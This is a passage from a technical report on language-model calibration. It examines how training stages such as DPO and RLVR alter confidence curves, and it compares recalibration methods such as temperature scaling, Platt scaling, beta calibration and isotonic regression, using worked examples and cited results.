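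Some developers publish checkpoints from within a training stage. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 and Pythia, and found that the models' internal features expanded and contracted while the loss fell steadily. An analyst could use such checkpoints to see whether the calibration curve's slope was already drifting before later training began. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a version of OLMo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, during which its score on a recall task fell from 0.59 to 0.51. A slope that falls steadily over many steps would be stronger evidence that training caused the change than a difference between two checkpoints.

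### Changing one part of the training

A clear change between two checkpoints shows that something in the intervening stage caused it, but not what, because each stage has its own data, loss, learning rate and length. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* therefore describes its comparisons of published stages as observational and says they don't isolate the effect of any one training objective. Stages with the same name can also differ between models, as with RLVR, which includes a KL penalty in OLMo 2 but not in OLMo 3.

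The remedy is to train two models that differ in one respect. The section on reinforcement learning describes one such experiment, which varied only the reward for stated confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* did something similar with DPO. It trained Mistral-7B on 3,000 pairs of responses, once with ordinary DPO, which puts no limit on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and once with a ceiling on that gap. The table gives confident errors as a share of 22,267 questions.

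| Passes through the data | Ordinary DPO | DPO with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.25% | 7.25% |
| 1 | 7.32% | 7.15% |
| 3 | 9.19% | 7.18% |
| 8 | 10.82% | 7.00% |
| 10 | 9.60% | 6.65% |

This is good evidence that the unlimited gap causes confident errors when training runs for several passes. After one pass, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and ordinary DPO had barely changed the starting model. But Tülu 3's confident errors more than doubled at its DPO stage, so its larger dataset or other settings may also have mattered.

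Researchers outside the original laboratory can run such experiments. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trained a treated model and a control with the scripts that the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo's developer, had published for OLMo 2. Its commands for the RLVR stages matched the originals apart from settings such as names, tracking and file locations. An analyst could run the same scripts with only the reward changed. Random variation between training runs can also change a curve's slope, so each version needs at least two or three runs.

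Each training stage starts from the model that the previous one produced, so testing only one order can't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherited. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, therefore trained three base models along five paths, each beginning with supervised tuning. They measured how much the models exaggerated an imbalance of opinions in the training data. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO followed DPO, and much stronger when DPO came last.

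They suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that most of its sampled answers agree, which leaves GRPO few differences to learn from. Similarly, if RLVR hardly changes the calibration slope after DPO, DPO may have left RLVR little to change, and the same RLVR stage could have a large effect on a base model. OLMo 3's RL-Zero checkpoints allow a direct test because they skip SFT and DPO.

### Order, data and size

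Measurements of output variety show that generalising from one model is risky. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens while OLMo 2 models wrote stories. Supervised tuning reduced this number more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter model, but less in the 13-billion-parameter model. Karouzos and colleagues instead measured the average difference in meaning among 16 responses to the same prompt, using two OLMo 3 models and 15 tasks.

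| Model | Measure | Loss at supervised tuning | Loss at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Plausible next tokens | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Plausible next tokens | 14.9% | 25.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | Difference in meaning | 62% | 4% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Difference in meaning | 38% | 23% |

The two OLMo 3 models have the same size and go through the same kinds of training, but on different data. Think's supervised examples came from only two teacher models, and training on them removed so much variety that little was left for DPO to remove. A researcher might conclude that DPO is nearly harmless after studying only Think, or that it causes most of the loss after studying only OLMo 2 13B. RL-Zero kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety, so reinforcement learning without the earlier stages removed little.

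These measurements are of variety, not calibration. A model can lose variety because it has stopped giving wrong answers, which may leave its calibration unchanged or improve it. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attribute only 38 per cent of the loss of variety to a narrower range of correct answers. So the stage that reduces variety most may not be the one that flattens the calibration curve. An analyst has to fit the slope at each stage and, where possible, for more than one size of model. *Answering in the User's Variety* lists OLMo 2 checkpoints for every stage at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

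### What each observation rules out

| Observation | Explanation it rules out or makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| The base model's slope is just as low on the same questions and prompt | Later training as the cause |
| The slope stays low after the analyst averages the log-odds of repeated runs | Random variation between runs |
| Every topic has a curve of the same shape | Opposite errors that cancel |
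| Original and reworded questions give the same curve | Memorised wording |
| Experts confirm nearly all of the confident errors | Wrong answer keys or overly strict grading |
| Average confidence rises between checkpoints on questions where their answers agree | A change in difficulty or accuracy |
| The slope changes between checkpoints on the same questions and prompt, and the interval for the change excludes zero | Chance, a different test or a different prompt |
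| The slope falls when reinforcement learning starts from the base model | Supervised tuning or DPO as a necessary step |
| The slope changes when only the reward changes, in repeated training runs | Training data, order of stages or length of training |
| The slope changes at different stages in models of different sizes or with different data | A fixed effect for each stage |

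## Choosing a recalibration method for each shape

An analyst can correct a calibration curve without knowing what caused its shape. Recalibration adjusts the stated probabilities after training without changing the model's weights, so the choice of method depends mainly on the curve's shape. The cause matters more when the questions or the model change and the analyst must decide whether the correction still applies.

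### One temperature for one slope

Temperature scaling changes only the slope. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the log-odds by a number T:

corrected log-odds = stated log-odds ÷ T

With several options, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

corrected probability of option k = p_k^(1/T) ÷ sum of p_j^(1/T) over all options

A T above 1 corrects extremity by moving the probabilities toward equal shares, and a T below 1 corrects hedging by moving them apart. The √3 multiplier that forecasters applied to averaged forecasts is a T of 0.58. In the earlier four-option example of extremity, a T of 2 recovers the true probabilities exactly. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, note that the formula gives the same result from a model's final probabilities as from its internal scores, so the analyst needs only the probability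 of every option.

To find T, the analyst minimises log loss on a set of labelled answers, meaning answers already marked right or wrong. Suppose a model states four probabilities equally often:

| Stated | Observed | Log-odds, stated → halved | Corrected with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 → 0.20 | 55% |
| 75% | 63% | 1.10 → 0.55 | 63% |
| 90% | 75% | 2.20 → 1.10 | 75% |
| 99% | 91% | 4.60 → 2.30 | 91% |

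The gaps are 5, 12, 15 and 8 points, so the ECE is 10 points. The slope is 0.5, and a temperature of 2 moves all four points onto the diagonal and lowers log loss from 0.616 to 0.553. Kadavath and colleagues made this kind of correction when they used a temperature of 2.5 for an RLHF model.

Estimating one number takes relatively little data, but the estimate can still be rough. With the 500 questions in the first section's example, the slope could be between about 0.36 and 0.63, so T could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.8. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss has a single best T as long as the model's top answer is wrong at least once. In a very small set, every answer may be right. The loss then keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the correction makes the model state 100 per cent every time. They suggest not letting T go below 1. That would also prevent any correction for hedging, so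 a model that hedges needs more labelled answers instead.

An analyst who uses sampled confidence should apply T to the share of matching answers and keep the sampling temperature fixed. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's writing is, uses the same formula as T but acts on every token as the model writes. It doesn't always have the expected effect on whole responses. Mattei and Loureiro give the example of a model that writes two tokens, where the second is almost certain after one first token and nearly a coin toss after the other. Lowering the temperature can make the coin-toss case more common, so over part of the temperature range the complete responses become more varied.

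### Adding an intercept

Platt scaling can shift the curve as well as change its slope:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

Temperature scaling is the special case where a is 0 and b is 1/T. To see what the intercept adds, suppose the four probabilities above are all for "yes", and the model is now also biased toward "yes", so that the observed log-odds are 0.8 lower than before. The right correction then has a = −0.8 and b = 0.5.

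| Stated | Observed | Best temperature (T = 4.2) | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 52% | 35% |
| 75% | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| 90% | 57% | 63% | 57% |
| 99% | 82% | 75% | 82% |

Temperature scaling reduces the ECE from 26 points to 10, and Platt scaling reduces it to zero. No temperature could take the first two probabilities below 50 per cent. The best temperature flattens the whole curve, which leaves three of the probabilities too high and the last one too low. It also misdiagnoses the curve, because a T of 4.2 suggests a slope of 0.24 when the real slope is 0.5.

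Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to more than two options. It gives each option an intercept and lets each corrected score depend on all the original scores, which takes 20 parameters for four options. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method in this family that never changes a model's top answer, so it is safer when the only fault is the slope. But if a model leans toward one option, some of its top answers are wrong for that reason, and a good correction should change them.

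The correction should act on log-odds. Some researchers instead fit the line to the probability itself:

corrected log-odds = A × stated probability + B

*Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that this version can't leave a calibrated model unchanged. With A = 4 and B = −2, for example, it keeps 50 per cent where it is but lowers 90 to 83 and 100 to 88. When Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) used it on a forecasting model that was already fairly well calibrated, in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, the ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.061.

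### Probabilities piled up near 100 per cent

The same choice of scale explains an older complaint about Platt scaling. In October 2024, Zellinger and Thomson (2024), in *Efficiently Deploying LLMs with Controlled Risk*, reported that it worked poorly on language models because their probabilities form a tight cluster near 1. They were fitting the line to the raw probability, where 99 and 99.9 per cent are almost the same number. Their remedy for multiple-choice questions was to transform the probability first:

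transformed value = log(1/(1 − p))

This turns 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent into 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. They fitted the line to only 50 labelled MMLU questions, tested it on the other 1,480, and repeated this for 100 random selections of the 50 questions. The ECE fell from 0.111 to 0.066 for a Llama 3 model with a billion parameters, and from 0.117 to 0.072 for one with three billion.

Log-odds have almost the same effect near the top of the scale, so Platt scaling on log-odds needs no further transformation. They are also safer for true-or-false checks, because Zellinger and Thomson's second formula, which is for these checks, jumps by 0.69 at 50 per cent as printed, while log-odds pass smoothly through zero there.

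A transformation can only spread out values that differ. If a model writes "100" for two thirds of its answers, any correction based only on that number gives them all the same new probability.

### Different slopes on the two sides

Beta calibration handles a curve that bends near the middle. It splits the log-odds into two parts and gives each part its own weight:

corrected log-odds = c + a × log p − b × log(1 − p)

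The slope at a stated probability p is a(1 − p) + bp, so it changes gradually from about a near 0 per cent, where log(1 − p) is almost zero, to about b near 100 per cent, where log p is almost zero. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) explains that setting a equal to b gives Platt scaling, and that also setting c to 0 gives temperature scaling. If a and b are both 1 and c is 0, the probabilities don't change.

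An earlier example had a model that was calibrated up to 50 per cent but too extreme above it. With equal numbers of cases at each value, the best fits are:

| Stated | Observed | Platt scaling | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 48% |
| 70% | 60% | 59% | 62% |
| 90% | 75% | 79% | 75% |

Platt scaling reduces the ECE from 5 points to 3, and beta calibration reduces it to 1. The fitted beta calibration parameters are a = 1.2, b = 0.27 and c = 0.58, so the slope in log-odds falls from 1.1 at a stated confidence of 10 per cent to 0.4 at 90 per cent.

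The fit is an ordinary logistic regression with two inputs, log p and −log(1 − p). It needs plenty of cases both above and below p = 0.5, or the estimate of one slope will be mostly noise. A negative a or b would reverse the order of some probabilities, so the software should keep both positive. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, warns that beta calibration can produce only certain shapes, and that a badly distorted curve may need a method with no fixed formula.

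### Letting the data draw the curve

Histogram binning is the simplest such method. It sorts the labelled answers into bins and replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency in its bin:

corrected probability = right answers in the bin ÷ all answers in the bin

Histogram binning can follow any shape, but each bin needs enough answers. With 100 answers and 75 per cent accuracy, the margin of error is 8 points, so ten bins need at least a thousand labelled answers, and more if most answers fall in the highest-confidence bins. Binning can also move two nearly equal probabilities far apart if they fall on either side of a bin's edge, and chance can give a higher-confidence bin a lower recalibrated probability than a lower-confidence one.

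Histogram binning is better suited to written confidence than to smooth probabilities. An analyst could give each common number its own bin. In the test described earlier, the analyst would then treat GPT-5.2's usual "95" as 85 per cent.

Isotonic regression removes the need to choose bins. It finds the recalibrated probabilities that have the smallest squared distance from the outcomes while never falling as the stated probability rises. The algorithm does this by merging neighbouring groups whose accuracies are out of order. If four groups of equal size have accuracies of 55, 70, 64 and 80 per cent, it merges the middle two and gives both a probability of 67 per cent.

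This freedom makes isotonic regression prone to overfitting on small datasets, as *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) notes. It is least reliable at the ends of the scale. If the 12 most confident answers are all right, isotonic regression sets their confidence to 100 per cent, even though a model with 90 per cent accuracy would get all 12 right 28 per cent of the time. If a new answer is then given 100 per cent confidence and turns out to be wrong, its log loss is infinite.

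*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these methods on five open models and three question sets. The table gives the average of a version of ECE adapted to the paper's confidence estimates. The first column is based on how confident an answer's wording sounded to a panel of other models.

| Method | Wording | Token confidence | Sampled confidence |
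|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.267 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.080 |
| Platt scaling | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.114 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| Histogram binning | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

A single temperature removed between 55 and 70 per cent of the error. Adding an intercept removed about two more points, and the more flexible curves did no better than the straight line. Isotonic regression looked much worse on another measure, which heavily penalises confident errors. For token confidence, it scored 1.65, compared with 0.50 for Platt scaling. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to instability on small calibration sets.

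### Subtracting a measured bias

If a model leans toward a word or an option's letter, the analyst may be able to measure the lean without any labelled answers and subtract it:

corrected log-odds = stated log-odds − measured bias

GPT-3 gives "positive" a probability of 61.8 per cent when the film review is empty, a bias of 0.48 in log-odds. Subtracting that bias from the log-odds of a real prediction lowers a 70 per cent probability of "positive" to 59 per cent. For questions with several lettered options, the analyst divides each option's probability by the model's general preference for that letter, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

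Subtraction changes only the intercept, so a model that is also too extreme stays too extreme. It can't fix a wrong base rate either, because an empty input doesn't show how often "yes" is right in the test. As noted earlier, an empty input can also give the wrong measurement.

Another way to remove a letter bias is to average the model's probabilities over different orders of the options. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested this on a Llama-3.1-8B model after supervised tuning, using MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. It reduced the ECE from 14.9 to 7.5 per cent. Some of this gain probably had nothing to do with letters, because averaging differing probabilities makes them less extreme.

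### A temperature for each question

All of these methods apply the same correction to answers with the same stated probability. That fails when the distortion depends on the question, as with the earlier example of a model overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about law. If the analyst can identify the groups of questions, the simplest remedy is to fit each group separately.

Adaptive temperature scaling is meant to find the differences automatically. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) added one layer to a chat model. The layer uses the model's internal state before each token to set a temperature for that token alone. They trained the layer on general instructions with answers by GPT-4, then measured ECE on other tests.

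| Model and test | Uncorrected | One temperature | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

The single temperature did badly in the first two rows partly because Xie and colleagues fitted it to whole responses, in which few tokens carry facts or answers. A temperature fitted to labelled MMLU questions would very likely have done better on MMLU. In the last row, the two methods have almost the same ECE, but the single temperature has the better Brier score (0.185 compared with 0.200).

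The training loss also has a setting, α, that controls how cautious the recalibrated probabilities are. When the model's top token is right, the loss is ordinary log loss with a weight of 1 − α. When the top token is wrong, the target is an equal probability for every token in the vocabulary, with a weight of α. If the layer could set the probabilities freely, its best odds for the top token would be about (1 − α)/α times the true odds. An α of 0.5 would then leave the true probability unchanged, while 0.6 would turn a true 70 per cent into 61. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 improved calibration on MMLU and harmed it on TriviaQA, so choosing α well requires labelled answers from the intended task.

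Thermometer also predicts temperatures, but it applies only one to each set of questions. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network on labelled data from many tasks. For a new task, the network reads each unlabelled question, suggests a temperature, and averages the suggestions:

T for the task = average of the network's output over all N questions

In the Thermometer paper's experiments, averaging the temperatures across a task's questions calibrated language models better than using a separate temperature for each question. The method adds about 0.5 per cent to the running time, and a Thermometer trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model also improved the calibration of the 70-billion version. However, a new task has to resemble the tasks used to train Thermometer.

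Research on a different problem, *speculative decoding*, also suggests that temperatures for individual tokens are hard to predict. Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one draft its tokens, and it works best when the two models' probabilities match. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that the ideal temperature for each token would have improved the match far more than a single temperature did. But all the predictors trained to estimate these temperatures did about as well as the single temperature, or slightly worse.

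Temperature scaling can't move a probability across 50 per cent, even with a different temperature for each question, so it couldn't correct the shift in the earlier example, where raters respond to style. Correcting a shift that varies by question requires either a calibrator that can move each probability up or down, or retraining, for instance with a reward for accurate confidence.

### The base model as a guide

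Labelled answers are expensive in fields such as medicine, where an expert has to mark them. Luo and colleagues use the base model's probabilities instead of labels, because its curve is usually near the diagonal. They choose the T that brings the chat model's probabilities on unlabelled questions as close as possible to the base model's. If the base model gives an answer 70 per cent and the chat model gives it 97, a T of 4.1 lowers the chat model's probability to 70.

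Fitting the chat model's temperature T to the base model's probabilities on every question overcorrects, because the two models sometimes choose different answers. Suppose the chat model gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent on a yes-or-no question and the base model gives it 30. Raising T moves the chat model's probability towards 50 per cent but never below it, so the best fit for that question is an infinite T. A few such questions can raise the overall T a good deal and leave the chat model underconfident. Luo and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which the models agree.

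Gemma-3-12B-Instruct's average ECE over 57 MMLU subjects fell from 23.7 to 8.6 per cent. Temperature scaling with labelled answers reached only 9.7 per cent, but it had to fit each subject's temperature to a validation set averaging about 27 questions. The guide can come from a different model family. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 21.2 to 7.0 per cent with the base version of Gemma 3 12B as its guide.

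The method inherits the guide's faults, such as choosing "none of the above" too rarely. It also fits T only to questions the models agree on, which tend to be easier, so the chat model may stay overconfident on the rest.

### Forecasts, and the limit on ranking

In May 2026, Dai and colleagues compared several corrections on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to questions that closed between April and July 2025, then tested them on 1,614 questions that closed later. The table below shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4. Its last column gives the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't.

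| Method | ECE | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.146 | 72.3% |
| Average of three forecasts | 0.100 | 0.143 | 73.6% |
| Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.129 | 72.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.129 | 72.4% |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.027 | 0.125 | 74.2% |

Platt scaling removed two thirds of the calibration error without changing the ranking, because it always gives a higher forecast a higher result. Isotonic regression can create ties, which explains the tiny difference in its ranking. Temperature scaling also preserves the order on yes-or-no questions. With more options, it can change the order of two questions, since the result depends on the probabilities of the rejected options too. For example, a temperature of 2 lowers the top answer from 55 to 39 per cent if three other options have 15 each, but only from 52 to 51 if one other option has 48.

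The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator improved the ranking because it reads the question as well as Claude's forecast. It is a separate language model with a billion parameters, which Dai and colleagues trained on 7,824 resolved questions, using both the outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. The human forecasts account for part of the gain, since the ranking was only 73.2 per cent without them.

### Corrections that don't transfer

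Dai and colleagues then applied the fitted corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. Both methods also worsened Qwen3-8B's calibration. The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator still lowered ECE, to about 0.06 for both models.

The most likely reason is a different base rate. On the original sites, Platt scaling raised four models from accuracies between 75 and 80 per cent to almost the same accuracy, about 83 per cent. We would expect this if most of the questions had the same outcome and the correction moved most forecasts to that side. On Kalshi, the models were right only about 60 per cent of the time, with or without the correction, so there was much less reason to shift forecasts in that direction.

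Corrections transferred better in the experiments by Yeh and colleagues. They fitted Platt scaling to one of three question sets, applied it to the others, and had a model reword its answers to match the corrected confidence. Calibration error fell on average for every pair of question sets, but by very different amounts. When confidence was measured from wording, a fit from MMLU reduced the error on TruthfulQA by 12 per cent, while TruthfulQA's own fit reduced it by 40 per cent. The borrowed correction was too weak because average confidence was 5 points above accuracy on MMLU and 36 points above it on TruthfulQA. Confidence was too high on all three sets, and a correction borrowed from a set where it was too low would have increased the error.

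A new version of a model can need a new correction too. Luo and colleagues measured the ECE of a Llama-3.1-8B model on MedMCQA after successive stages of training. It was 14.9 per cent after supervised tuning, 25.1 per cent after DPO and 25.2 per cent after RLVR. A temperature fitted after supervised tuning would presumably have been too weak after DPO, but one fitted after DPO might still have worked after RLVR. The failure of the √3 correction on GPT-5.1 may be another example.

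### Matching the method to the shape

| Shape | First method to try | Labelled answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extremity with one slope | Temperature, T above 1 | A few hundred, or none with a base model as guide |
| Hedging with one slope | Temperature, T below 1 | A few hundred |
| Whole curve shifted to one side | Platt scaling with b fixed at 1, or subtraction of a measured bias | A few hundred, or none for subtraction |
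| Shift and wrong slope together | Platt scaling | Several hundred |
| Different slopes on the two sides | Beta calibration | Several hundred on each side |
| Irregular curve | Isotonic regression or histogram binning | A thousand or more |
| Clumps at round numbers | Histogram binning, one bin per number | About a hundred per number |
| Opposite errors on different topics | A separate fit for each topic | A few hundred per topic |
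| Shift that varies by question | A calibrator that reads the question, or retraining | Thousands |

The numbers of answers are rough guides based on the margins of error in the earlier examples. Recalibrating on just fifty answers can remove much of a large error, as it did for Zellinger and Thomson, but fifty answers are too few to tell two similar shapes apart.

The analyst should first divide the labelled answers at random into a fitting set and a test set, keeping questions about the same passage in the same set. The prompt, the kind of confidence and the grading rule should match those that will be used in deployment. The analyst should then fit temperature scaling on the fitting set and measure log loss or the Brier score on the test set. ECE alone is not enough, because even the constant spam filter has an ECE of zero.

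A more flexible method is worth using only if it lowers the test score by more than chance would. In the worked example with the bias toward "yes", log loss is 0.892 without a correction, 0.651 with the best temperature and 0.623 with Platt scaling. The analyst can bootstrap the test questions to check whether the difference between temperature and Platt scaling is larger than chance would produce. If two methods' scores are too close to tell which is better, the method with fewer fitted parameters is less likely to fail on new questions.

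The analyst should then redraw the curve from the test set, with separate plots for the answer "yes" and for each large topic, to check for any remaining departure from the diagonal. After each model update, the analyst can run the same labelled questions through the new version with the old correction in place. If the curve no longer follows the diagonal, the analyst needs to refit the correction, and may need a different method if the shape has changed.
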